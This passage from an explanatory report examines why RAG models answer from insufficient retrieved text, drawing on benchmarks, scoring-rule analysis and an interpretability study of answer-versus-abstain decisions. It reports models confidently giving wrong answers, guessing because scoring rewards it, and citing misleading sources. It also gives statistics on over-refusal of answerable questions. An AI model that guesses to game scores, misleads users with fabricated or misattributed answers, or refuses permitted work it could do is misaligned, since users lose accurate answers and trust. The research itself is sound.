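| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

The paper does not name the collection behind these figures. One of its captions gives Gemini's 100% for FreshQA, but the other two models' figures do not fit that collection. The paper's accuracy results imply that, with retrieved text, Claude answered about 64% of the FreshQA questions correctly and GPT-4o about 79%. Claude could have abstained on at most 36% of the questions and GPT-4o on at most 21%, so their figures of 52% and 31.2% must come from another collection or another run.

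The fall in abstention is also weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because it covers all the questions, including those for which the retrieved text contained the answer, and a model should stop abstaining on those. The instructions may have contributed too. The main prompt for the tests with retrieved text required replies to end with "The answer is:" and did not offer "I don't know" as a choice. The paper prints only one prompt without retrieved text, listed for a smaller model, and it did offer that choice.

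The better evidence is what models did when the context was insufficient. On the three collections, Joren and colleagues found that models then tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially when a question required several facts. They also tested 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had labelled by hand. They had made these pairs difficult on purpose, often by including text that names the person or thing in the question but lacks the answer. The text was insufficient in 52 of them, with these results:

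| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

Every model abstained on at least half of these pairs, but three of the five gave a wrong answer on more than a third. Claude's error rate was much higher than on the pairs with sufficient context, where it was only 3.2%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed from 12.7%. With 52 pairs, a single answer changes a model's rate by almost 2 percentage points, so the order of the models is unreliable.

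### Right answers from insufficient text

On the three larger collections, the large models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues read such cases to find out how the models got them right.

Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that guesses has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year, or on a choice between two bands. A model can also get lucky with an ambiguous question. One question asked for the spouse of a film's cast member without saying which one, and the model happened to pick the intended cast member.

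In other cases the model had to add to a partial answer in the retrieved text. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role from its training. Another question required the model to infer that a video game called *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

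The model may also have known the whole answer already. Joren and colleagues believe this explains most of the correct answers, although many remained after they removed questions that a model could answer without retrieval. Some cases were labelling errors, because the model that judged whether the retrieved text was sufficient agreed with people only 93% of the time. The researchers did not count how many cases each explanation covers.

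The 35–62% range does not hold everywhere. It was 8–23% on the hand-labelled pairs, and models can rely on memory even less with a private collection, because they have probably never seen details such as the warranty terms for heater B.

### Tests of newer models

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers started with 100 questions that the leading models all answered correctly from a Wikipedia passage. Language models then edited the question or the passage to create one of six kinds of problem, such as a missing fact, two contradictory figures, or a question about a company division that does not exist. This produced 1,600 test items. A second set of 1,506 items gave the model ten passages instead of one. About a third of the edit types were mild enough that the model should still answer,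 so the researchers could also measure over-refusal (abstaining when the text contains the answer).

Models had to either answer or return a code identifying the problem. With one passage, GPT-4o answered 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, while o4-mini answered 21.5%. But GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 17.8% for o4-mini. Elsewhere in the paper, Muhamed and colleagues report that GPT-4o refused 88.4% of the unanswerable questions, which would mean it failed to refuse about 12%, not 4.3%. With ten passages, Amazon's Nova-Premier answered 53.7% of the questions it should have refused.

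The study's best-known measure, refusal accuracy, is stricter because it counts a refusal only if the model also gives the right reason. A model can therefore score below 50% even if it refused at least half of the unanswerable questions. The best scores were 73.0% with one passage (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% with ten (DeepSeek-R1).

Missing facts were the easiest problem for models, with refusal accuracy between 76% and 98% on the single-passage items. This category is the closest to the heater shop, but the scores may overstate how well models would do there, for two reasons. Models defaulted to the "missing information" code when something was wrong, so they were often right when information really was missing. The test also removed the fact without replacing it, while the heater shop's prompt contains another product's warranty in place of the missing one.

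*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) bases its test on the wiki for *Minecraft*, a video game whose developers keep adding new items. The retriever could search only the pages as they stood on March 31, 2025. Those pages contained the answers to 700 of the 1,000 questions, and the other 300 were about later additions.

One of the 300 questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the search returns pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own number. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is not a recognized item, that it would therefore provide 0 points, and that golden horse armor provides 7.

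Thakur and colleagues call the second kind of reply a premise denial and do not count it as abstention, because the model had no basis for saying whether the item existed. In the heater shop example, a premise denial would be telling the customer that heater B does not exist.

They tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning both on and off, which made 40 configurations. With five retrieved chunks, the models correctly abstained on 56.4% of the unanswerable questions on average. They denied the premise on another 13.8%, which leaves about 30% on which they attempted an answer. The averages conceal large differences:

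| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning on | 15.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% |

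Gemini 2.5 Flash came first partly because it declined so many questions, both answerable and unanswerable. Gemma 4 31B did almost as well at much less cost, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to screen the questions. They kept an unanswerable question only if Gemma labeled it as not answered by the retrieved pages.

In DeclineCraft, retrieval made models more likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. Without it, they abstained on an average of only 17.1% of them. Retrieval also made models attempt more of the answerable questions (97.3% on average, up from 90.6%). These results don't contradict the fall in abstention that Joren and colleagues reported, because their figures mix answerable and unanswerable questions.

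Retrieval can also make a model abstain too often. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an AI system for research groups, compared models with and without five retrieved abstracts. With the abstracts, abstention rose from 22.6% to 74.9% for one Qwen model and from 4.0% to 49.8% for another, and both models' overall scores fell. When the search missed the relevant document, the models treated the information as unavailable instead of answering from memory.

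None of the 27 models in DeclineCraft is among the strongest now available. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests several of the strongest, though its agents answer questions from satellite images instead of retrieved text. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each abstained in 35 of 36 runs on questions with insufficient evidence. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36, but it also declined in 38.8% of its runs on questions about what an image shows. It declined 25 of those questions on every attempt, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time.

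*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the researchers replaced the correct option with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5.05 percentage points on average. It rose most for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, by about 11 points each. The result depends on whether a model knows the subject well enough to recognize that every option is wrong, as well as on its willingness to abstain. Still, it suggests that strong models can fail to notice that the right answer is missing when the wrong ones are plausible.

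### Do larger or reasoning models abstain more?

Larger models answer more questions correctly, but the evidence that they abstain better is weak. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Most of these questions, such as those with false premises or unknown answers, do not involve retrieved text. Average abstention hardly changed between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

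In RefusalBench, refusal accuracy rose with model size in two of three model families. It roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across the sizes of OLMo-2, but stayed below 17% for every size of Qwen 1.5. Muhamed and colleagues write in their abstract that scale does not improve performance, which is too strong for Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2.

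In DeclineCraft, abstention was not significantly associated with model size across 20 open-weight models, or with release date across all 27. The larger models did answer the answerable questions more accurately. Twenty models are too few to rule out a modest effect of size, but a strong effect would probably have shown up.

Commercial RAG services with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three services, which were right 97.0% to 98.0% of the time when they answered. Google's Gemini declined 0.2% of questions, OpenAI's service declined 3.3% and CustomGPT.ai declined 11.1%.

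Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. They compared a DeepSeek R1 model with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models' intermediate steps often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. On mathematics problems with a missing quantity, they often made one up.

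The effect of reasoning on abstention in RAG varies by model. Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models with reasoning on and off. Without retrieval, reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average, and many of the lost abstentions became premise denials. With retrieved text, the average change was only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Correct abstention rose by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by an average of 11.6 points in the other seven. In RefusalBench, giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point. A developer can't assume that reasoning will help or harm abstention in a RAG system without testing the model.

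### Why rates from different tests don't compare

Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 71.3% of the unanswerable questions in DeclineCraft but in only 5 of 36 runs (14%) in EarthRecord. The model's rate depends on the test, so comparing models within one test is much safer than comparing rates across tests.

Results differ between tests partly because some use text much closer to the question than others. Each DeclineCraft question begins with a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, which leads the search to familiar but unhelpful pages. When the researchers removed the scenarios, average abstention across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

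Abstention also varied with the search method. Across 12 models, it averaged 59.4% with BM25, 52.2% with an embedding model, and 54.7% when the researchers merged the two. It fell to 49.8% when they also added a reranker and had a language model rewrite the query. This modestly supports the earlier inference that a reranker leads to more hallucinations when the store lacks the answer. The reranker alone lowered average abstention by only about 2 points, and few of the differences for individual models were significant.

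Some tests go further and put a false answer in the text. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the correct answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one and treated abstention as the only correct response. Under Joren and colleagues' standard, such a passage can still be sufficient context, so the same reply could pass one test and fail the other. A model has to doubt the text to abstain on Setiawan's passages, whereas in DeclineCraft it only has to notice that the text is about something else.

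The prompt can change the rate even more. DeclineCraft normally lets models use their own memory, but Thakur and colleagues also tested a sample of their questions with one retrieved chunk each and the RefusalBench prompt, which restricts models to the supplied text. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% under the usual prompt. Many of the refusals on answerable questions followed the instruction correctly, because the single chunk was the source of the question only 46% of the time.

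Researchers disagree about what counts as abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues accept replies that express uncertainty or add caveats, as judged by a small Llama model that matched human labels 88% of the time. Joren and colleagues told their judge to treat "invalid question" like "I don't know", so it might accept some premise denials that don't count as abstention in DeclineCraft. Counting premise denials would raise DeclineCraft's average from 56.4% to about 70%. When Thakur and colleagues repeated their analysis under that looser rule, retrieval still increased abstention, but their findings on reasoning and release date changed.

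## Why does a model answer instead of saying that the text is not enough?

How developers score models, the computation before the first word of a reply, and the wording of the prompt may each partly explain why a model answers when the text is not enough. These explanations are compatible, because scoring can influence training, training determines the computation, and the prompt is the computation's input.

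### Scoring that rewards guessing

If an exam gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, students have a reason to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models encourage guessing in the same way.

Suppose the heater shop's model takes such a test, and "24 months" has a 30% chance of being correct. Answering has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, while "I don't know" scores 0. Answering would still be better if the chance were 1%. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong scoring, because at least one answer has some chance of earning the point.

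A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstention still scores 0, an answer with probability *p* of being correct is worth giving only when

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being correct exceeds | Expected score of a 30% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
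| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scoring can favor models that guess.

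In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added tests on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without retrieved text. The last two columns below show scores for the same replies under different penalties.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
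| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

Right-or-wrong scoring ranks o4-mini higher, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The same scoring can discourage developers from adopting a remedy. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy also fell for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four.

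These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much of a model's behavior it causes. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules. GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate shows that a developer can release a model that abstains often despite the incentive.

Models do sometimes abstain when their confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B without giving it a confidence threshold for answering. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6%, and it abstained more at lower confidence. If that confidence is accurate, the model behaves as though a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0.386 ÷ 0.614 = 0.63 points. It therefore doesn't always guess, as a student might on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, but it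 still gives many answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails. Retrieved text may also make a guess seem safer than it is. If the sentence about heater A raises the model's estimate of the chance that "24 months" is correct from 30% to 80%, answering looks worthwhile even with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) offers some indirect evidence for this. When researchers asked for confidence ratings on the same unfinished reasoning, the ratings were higher on average if the prompt included extra context.

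### The margin between answering and abstaining

Earlier studies had found that a model's internal activity carries information about whether a question is answerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside ten models to find out why they still answer when a question is unanswerable. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

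They measured each model's choice just before the first token of its reply. At that point the model has computed a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers identified 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is the highest logit among the answering tokens minus the highest among the abstaining tokens:

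$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in C}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in A}z_t(x)$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the logit of token *t* for the prompt *x*, *C* is the set of answering tokens and *A* is the set of abstaining tokens. Suppose the strongest answering token for the heater question is "24", at 18.2, and the strongest abstaining token is "Unfortunately", at 16.9. The margin is +1.3, so the model starts to answer. In the study, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the full reply answered or abstained 97.6% of the time. Most of the mismatches were replies that began as an answer and then abstained.

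The main experiments used 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ. Only KUQ does not supply text with each question. The figures below are averages over the ten models.

| Collection | Text supplied | Why some questions are unanswerable | AUROC | Unanswerable questions where the margin favors answering | Answerable questions where it favors abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | None | They concern unsolved problems or future events | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
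| SQuAD 2.0 | A passage | The passage does not support an answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | Several documents | A necessary document is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

The margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions well, with an average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.811 across all models and collections. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

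A high AUROC does not guarantee that the model abstains at the right times. Suppose two answerable questions had margins of 4 and 3, and two unanswerable ones had margins of 2 and 1. The AUROC would be a perfect 1, but every margin would be above zero, so the model would answer all four. In the study, the margin favored an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

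The rate was highest on SQuAD 2.0. Of the three collections, it is the closest to the heater shop's problem, because its unanswerable questions look as if the passage could answer them.

### Tracing the margin to parts of the model

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. This lets researchers split the margin, to a close approximation, into a sum:

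$$\Delta(x)=\kappa(x)+\sum_k v_k(x)$$

*v<sub>k</sub>* is the contribution of component *k*, meaning one head or MLP, and κ is the sum of the small remaining terms. A positive contribution moves the margin toward an answer and a negative one toward abstention. In the heater example, contributions of +4.0 and +1.2 from earlier layers and −3.9 from a later one would give the margin of +1.3.

To find which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of 72 to 87 candidates per model. A gate scales a component's output by a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The test then had these steps:

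1. Adjust all the gates together so that the margin rises on answerable questions and falls on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, continue with added pressure to close every gate. A component whose gate stays open counts as "commitment-promoting".
3. Return to the settings from step 1 and continue with pressure to open every gate. A component whose gate stays closed counts as "abstention-promoting".

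The researchers discarded components whose gates simply followed the pressure. They ran the test from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight. The remaining components, which they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, made up 2.0% to 11.8% of the heads and MLPs in each model.

The timing of the contributions suggests why models answer when they should abstain. The running total moved toward an answer through about the first 80% of the layers, even when the model went on to abstain correctly, and in those cases it then fell sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the total rose through about 90% of the layers and then fell too little to bring the margin below zero.

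The positions of the components fit this pattern more clearly in some models than in others. In the first 80% of the layers, components that promote commitment outnumbered those that promote abstention by 3.4 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 1.1 to 1 in the two Gemma models.

The researchers also tested the components' strength by multiplying their outputs. When they tripled the abstention-promoting outputs, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but unnecessary abstention rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. When they multiplied these outputs by 100, the models still answered about 27% of unanswerable questions. Multiplying the commitment-promoting outputs by 100 nearly eliminated unnecessary abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention signal is too weak to guarantee abstention. However, a hundredfold change takes a model far outside normal operation,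 so the tripling results are more informative.

The evidence also doesn't support as clear a division as the names of the two groups suggest. The test labels a component by the type of question on which its contribution is larger, so a component that moves the margin toward an answer on every question can count as "abstention-promoting" if its effect is stronger on unanswerable questions.

Removing components also gave mixed results. Removing the abstention-promoting components made six of the ten models answer more often, as expected, but the other four answered less often. Removing the commitment-promoting components made nine of the ten answer more often, the opposite of what the name implies. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and AUROC fell by 0.17 on average without them.

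In one example, Ministral 3B answered even though the circuit pushed it toward abstention. According to the passage, many of the Labour Party's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament after an election. The question was whose key figures did return, and the model replied that Labour's did not. The circuit's contributions summed to −5.22, toward abstention, but the rest of the model contributed about +6.6, so the final margin was about +1.4 in favor of answering. The circuit clearly affects the decision, but here the push toward an answer came from outside it.

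### An abstention policy based on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide when the model should abstain. The network receives each of the circuit's contributions separately, whereas the margin adds everything into one number. Averaged over the three collections, the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. A similar network that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached 69.4%, which is good evidence that the circuit's components are especially informative.

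However, most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary abstentions. The published accuracy, precision and recall figures imply the following rates on the test questions:

| Collection | Unanswerable questions answered: by default → with the policy | Answerable questions declined: by default → with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
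| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

The policy barely reduced wrong answering on one of the two collections that supply text, and more than doubled it on the other. A stricter threshold for answering would lower those rates but cause more unnecessary abstentions. As published, the policy mainly reduces over-refusal when the prompt contains text.

The researchers also applied the policy without retraining to HotpotQA, where distractors replace the supporting passages in the unanswerable cases. The models' default decisions were already right 82% to 92% of the time, and the policy raised this to between 86% and 95%.

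### Does the prompt imply that an answer exists?

Asking someone to answer from the passages below implies that the passages contain the answer. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses two prompts with the same retrieved text. The only instruction in the first is to "Answer the QUESTION using the CONTEXT below". The second adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the context lacks the answer. Taken literally, the first prompt leaves the heater shop's model with no acceptable reply. The drafting prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026), which supplies no passages, even forbids "unknown" and calls for the best concise answer if the model is unsure.

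Wording of this kind can greatly change how often a model abstains. In one SimpleQA test, Kalai and colleagues told models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%.

That instruction is much more forceful than a plain request to use the context, and the test had no retrieved passages. The stricter prompt tried in DeclineCraft doesn't isolate the effect of an implied answer either, because it changed several things at once. Direct evidence is lacking, and would require an experiment that keeps the questions and passages fixed and changes only whether the request assumes that the answer is present.

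There is better evidence on whether the mere presence of text makes a model answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave Qwen-2.5-7B the same questions with different chunks. They chose irrelevant chunks that resembled the questions in wording and meaning. Their published rates imply these outcomes, as shares of all questions:

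| Chunks in the prompt | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 40.0% | 57.3% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36.3% | 10.7% | 53.0% |
| One useful and nine irrelevant | 0% | 86.3% | 13.7% |

The model declined to answer far more often when given irrelevant chunks, as models did on the unanswerable questions in DeclineCraft. This suggests that not just any text encourages the model to answer. But the share of wrong answers hardly changed, because the model no longer gave most of the correct answers it had given without retrieval.

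How close the text comes to answering the question seems to matter more. *I Don't Know* (2026) tested 30 questions with relevant, incomplete and irrelevant context. A plain RAG system using a GPT model answered 22 of the 30 confidently with relevant context and 19 with incomplete context. The same system using a Mistral model answered only 8 confidently with incomplete context. With irrelevant context, the GPT system and its three more cautious versions expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 replies. Thirty questions are too few for precise rates, but the difference between incomplete and irrelevant context is large.

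### Copying from the text and recalling from memory

Once a model starts to answer, it can copy from the prompt or recall something from training. *ERA* (2026) sorts questions by whether the model's memory, the retrieved text, both or neither contains the answer. Applied to copying and recall, the four cases look like this:

| | Text contains the answer | Text lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory contains it** | Copying and recall can both be correct | Recall can be correct, but copying a near miss is wrong |
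| **Memory lacks it** | Copying can be correct, but recall is a guess | Copying a near miss is wrong, and recall is a guess |

The heater shop's question belongs in the bottom right cell, where only abstention is reliable.

Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that traced copying and recall to partly different components. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, copy from the prompt. After the model has written "The warranty runs for", an induction head can find the same words in the retrieved chunk and raise the logit of "24", the token that followed them there. Factual recall depends more on MLPs, which can raise the logits of tokens the model learned to associate with the subject.

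Copying and recall therefore compete through the same set of logits. If copying raises the logit for "24" to 18.2 and recall raises the logit for "12" to 17.5, the model is more likely to write "24". The conflict does not by itself make the model abstain, because only the strongest answering token affects the commit-abstain margin. If the logit for "Unfortunately" is 16.9, the margin is +1.3 whether the logit for "12" is 17.5 or 2. Some other component would have to detect the conflict and raise the logits of the abstaining tokens.

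Copying from retrieved text fails when the text is off topic, and irrelevant text can also keep a model from using what it knows. Zhou and colleagues separately analyzed the questions that Qwen-2.5-7B could usually answer from memory. Without retrieved text, it answered about 78% of them correctly in the main test. With ten irrelevant chunks, it answered 14.5% correctly, declined to answer 35.5% and gave wrong answers to the other 50%. The study shows that correct memories are easy to disrupt in a model of this size, but it does not show how many of the wrong answers the model copied from the chunks.

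Recall goes wrong for a different reason, which is that a model learns patterns during its initial training on large amounts of text, and arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model's error rate on such facts after this stage is at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training can lower this error rate by teaching the model to abstain.

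A model trained without heater B's warranty has still been trained on many others, so it can produce a plausible period such as 36 months.

Researchers also disagree about what a model should do when it knows the answer but the text lacks it. *ERA* treats answering from memory as the ideal response, but in a RAG-only system such as the heater shop's, that counts as a hallucination. Training a model to rely on its memory could help a general assistant but make a support desk's answers harder to check.

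### Evidence on the largest models

The commit-abstain results may not hold for the largest models. Nguyen and colleagues extended the policy to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, where it improved decisions on the two unseen collections by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but both models are far smaller than the largest ones. The gating test requires access to a model's internal computation, so outside researchers can't run it on models that companies offer only as an online service.

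The margin may also be less informative for models that reason at length before answering. It describes the choice before the first token, but a reasoning model can identify a missing fact hundreds of tokens later, or accept text that only nearly answers the question. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly described how the decision changes while a model writes.

The evidence for the other explanations has similar gaps. Kalai and colleagues tested large commercial models, but without retrieved passages, and Zhou and colleagues got their main results from models with about 7 billion parameters. So it is unclear how much scoring, internal computation and prompt wording each contribute when one of the largest models answers from a near-miss passage.

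## When does the error reach the user, and when is it stopped?

When a model answers from a near-miss passage, the error doesn't always reach the user. The off-topic chunk, or the answer built on it, can be stopped at five points: a relevance filter, the model that writes the answer, a check on the finished answer, the citation, and the reader. Many systems have only some of these.

### Five points where the error can stop

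Before retrieved chunks reach the model, a relevance filter discards those whose similarity scores are too low or that another model judges irrelevant. It should catch text on a different subject, but off-topic text that closely resembles the question is more likely to pass. If the filter discards every chunk, the software may still send the question alone to the model, which can then answer from memory. To prevent this, the developer has to program the system to reply that it found nothing.

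If the chunk passes the filter, the model may still abstain, though abstention rates vary widely between models and tests.

An answer check compares the finished answer with the retrieved text and blocks or flags claims the text doesn't support. A number copied from the wrong document, such as heater A's 24 months, can pass because it appears in the retrieved text.

A citation helps stop an error only if the reader looks up the source, and the software has to attach it to the right claim and point to the right passage. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led test of commercial legal research tools, reports that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled court decision without citing the decision. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any decision flagged as no longer good law. If so,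 lawyers had no citation to check for the claims most likely to be false.

A model can also answer correctly but cite the wrong place in its sources. According to The Decoder, the CiteVQA benchmark gives a model no credit for such an answer. Researchers at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who built the benchmark, call this mismatch "attribution hallucination".

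The reader is the last person who can catch the error and has the hardest job, because they must open the source, read it, and notice that it concerns another product, year or court. A customer who owns heater B might spot heater A's name on the manual, but only if the link leads to the cover and not just to the warranty sentence. Long answers take longer to check because each extra claim must be verified. In the legal study, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 and 175 for the other two tools.

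### What the model can do with an off-topic chunk

Suppose a user asks how high Kilimanjaro is, and the search returns only this sentence: "Mount Kenya, the second-highest mountain in Africa, rises to 5,199 metres." Most models can give the correct height, 5,895 metres, without a search. The model could respond in five main ways.

| What the model does | Reply | Correct? | How it looks to a reader |
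|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | "The documents don't give Kilimanjaro's height." | No answer | Makes no claim that needs support |
| Ignores the chunk and answers from memory | "5,895 metres", with no citation | Yes | Unsupported |
| Copies a fact about the wrong mountain | "5,199 metres", citing the chunk | No | Well supported, since the number is in the source |
| Answers from memory and cites the chunk | "5,895 metres", citing the chunk | Yes | Well supported until the reader opens the source |
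| Fills the gap by inference | "As Africa's highest mountain, slightly over 5,199 metres", citing the chunk | No | Well supported, since the source contains the starting point |

Here, a wrong answer can look better supported than a correct one. The only reply with the correct height and no misleading citation looks the weakest, while a reader who quickly searches the source for the wrong, copied height, "5,199", will find it.

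The inferred answer is harder to catch than the copied one. The source sentence does imply that one African mountain is higher than Mount Kenya, and the reader may know that it is Kilimanjaro. But the source gives no height difference, so a reader who follows the reasoning may accept the word "slightly" without noticing that it is unsupported.

When the model answers correctly from memory, a developer who measures only accuracy won't notice that the search failed. Suppose a developer tests a pipeline on 100 questions about famous places. The search finds the answer to 70, and the model answers all of those correctly. It also answers 20 of the other 30 correctly from memory. The pipeline scores 90%, even though the search failed on 30% of the questions. If the developer then uses the pipeline on a company's private documents and the search works equally well, accuracy falls to about 70%, because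 the model has no memory of those documents.

This also happens in real tests. In Joren and colleagues' study, models gave correct answers even when the retrieved text was insufficient. A developer can expose the fault by scoring the search separately, or by testing the pipeline on facts the model cannot have learned.

### A calculation with 1,000 questions

This example uses invented rates to show how the stages combine. A support system receives 1,000 questions, and its store lacks the answer to 200 of them. For each of these, the search returns off-topic chunks that would lead to a wrong answer if nothing stopped them. The citation and the reader share a row because a citation helps only if someone reads the source.

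| Stage | Share of errors it stops | Errors stopped | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance filter | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Model abstains | 60% | 84 | 56 |
| Answer check | 50% | 28 | 28 |
| Reader opens the citation | 25% | 7 | 21 |

No single stage stops more than 60% of the errors, but the stages together appear to stop almost 90%. The remaining 21 errors affect 10.5% of the unanswerable questions and 2.1% of all questions.

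These stages can also block good answers to the other 800 questions. If the filter, the model and the answer check each wrongly blocked 5% of the good answers that reached them, the system would withhold 800 × (1 − 0.95³), or about 114, good answers.

### Why multiplying the rates is too optimistic

The calculation multiplies the share of errors that each stage misses: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.105. This is valid only if each rate describes the errors that actually reach that stage:

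$$P(\text{error reaches user})=m_1\times m_{2\mid 1}\times m_{3\mid 1,2}\times m_{4\mid 1,2,3}$$

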